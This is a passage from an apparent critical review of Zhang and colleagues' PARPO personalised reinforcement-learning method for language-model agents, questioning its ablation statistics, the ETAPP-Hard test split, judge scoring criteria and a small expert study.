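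Some of the other rows make it hard to trust differences of this size. Removing the whole learned preference model lowers the score by 0.010, but removing only one of its two parts lowers it by about 0.05. Half a model may mislead the policy more than no model does. But six very different versions all score between 0.7188 and 0.7247, which could also mean that most runs reach about 0.72 and the full system's run happened to score high. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also label the score "judge_best" in the table's caption, which suggests that they took the best score each run reached during training. Doing so inflates the scores, especially for runs whose scores fluctuate more.

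The number of test tasks is probably small. The full system's marks are all exact multiples of 1/64, which is what averaging whole-number marks over 64 tasks would give. If the judge score has a standard deviation of 0.15 between tasks, the standard error of the average over 64 tasks is 0.019, and the standard error of the difference between two independent averages is 0.027. The gain of 0.046 would then be less than two standard errors, though scoring both versions on the same tasks could make the comparison more precise. The marks of the version without user statistics aren't multiples of 1/64, so the two versions may not have been scored in the same way.

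### Baseline, divisor, or neither

If the gain is real, the ablation doesn't show which change produced it, because removing the user statistics removes both the lower limit on the baseline and the division by the user's standard deviation. The division is the likelier cause, since on B's figures, with $\gamma=1$, the limit applied in only about 13% of groups.

The benefit may also come from using a stored standard deviation instead of each group's own, rather than from accounting for differences between users. Suppose the judge's marks, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for one group of responses and 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0 for another. GRPO divides by the group's own standard deviation, so the best response gets an advantage of 1.7 in the first group and 1.3 in the second. With a stored standard deviation of 0.15, the advantages are 1.0 and 2.7. Using the stored value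 therefore gives less weight than GRPO does to a group in which one response happened to get an extra mark, and more to a group with large differences in quality. A single running standard deviation shared by all 16 personas would have the same effect.

A smaller divisor also has the same effect as a larger weight on personalisation, because PARPO adds the personalised advantage to the general one with fixed weights. A trainer without user statistics might get part of the gain by adjusting the personalisation weight.

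Testing three more versions would separate these possibilities: the group mean with the user's standard deviation, PARPO's baseline with the group's standard deviation, and the group mean with one running standard deviation for everybody. Wang and colleagues included such a control when they ran P-GRPO with one cluster. The PARPO experiments lack one, although the claim that each user needs their own statistics depends on it.

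Zhang and colleagues also compared PARPO with GRPO and two GRPO variants on the 8-billion-parameter model, without the learned preference model or the skill memory. PARPO had the highest rewards and success rates on both ETAPP and ETAPP-Hard, and its policy didn't move unusually far from the starting point. The extra components therefore can't be the only source of the gain. But PARPO differs from GRPO both in normalising the two rewards separately and in using user statistics, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the statistics either.

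Results on the e-commerce benchmark, SJAgent, offer less support for personalisation than the overall score suggests. A language model scores each report for a merchant on five criteria, including how well it matches the merchant's profile. With the 4-billion-parameter model, the full system led SkillRL by 0.33 points out of 4 on data accuracy but by only 0.04 on the profile match. GiGPO, a GRPO variant without user statistics, was 0.002 behind the full system on the profile match. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the full system's lead over SkillRL on that criterion was larger, at 0.12.

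### Familiar users and a small human study

The ETAPP-Hard test set has no new users and hardly any new tasks. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 difficult instructions, paired each with all 16 personas, shuffled the 3,200 pairs and set aside a tenth for testing. For a typical test item, the training set therefore includes the same instruction paired with 13 or 14 of the other 15 personas. The test mainly measures whether the policy can handle new combinations of users and tasks that were already in its training data.

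The scoring of personalisation on ETAPP-Hard also has a problem. A language model wrote each instruction for one randomly chosen persona, using that persona's profile and data, and at the same time listed the points a personalised response should cover. The published procedure then reuses the instruction for the other 15 personas without a step that rewrites those points. A judge that follows the original points closely may therefore reward a response for suiting the wrong persona.

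The only human evaluation was a blinded study in which fifteen experts rated responses to 20 ETAPP tasks for relevance to the question, relevance to the user and readability. They gave the full system a higher average than SkillRL, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the largest lead on relevance to the user. Four language-model judges also ranked it first. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small. Adding experts would make the ratings of these responses more precise, but how well the results generalise to other tasks depends on the number of tasks tested. With 20 tasks, an average lead must be nearly half its standard deviation across tasks to be significant at the 5% level.

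The experts didn't compare PARPO with GRPO or with the version without user statistics, so their ratings apply to the system as a whole. The users were also invented. An expert can check that a shopping suggestion suits a vegan blogger in Los Angeles, but an invented blogger has no scoring habits for a running mean to correct.
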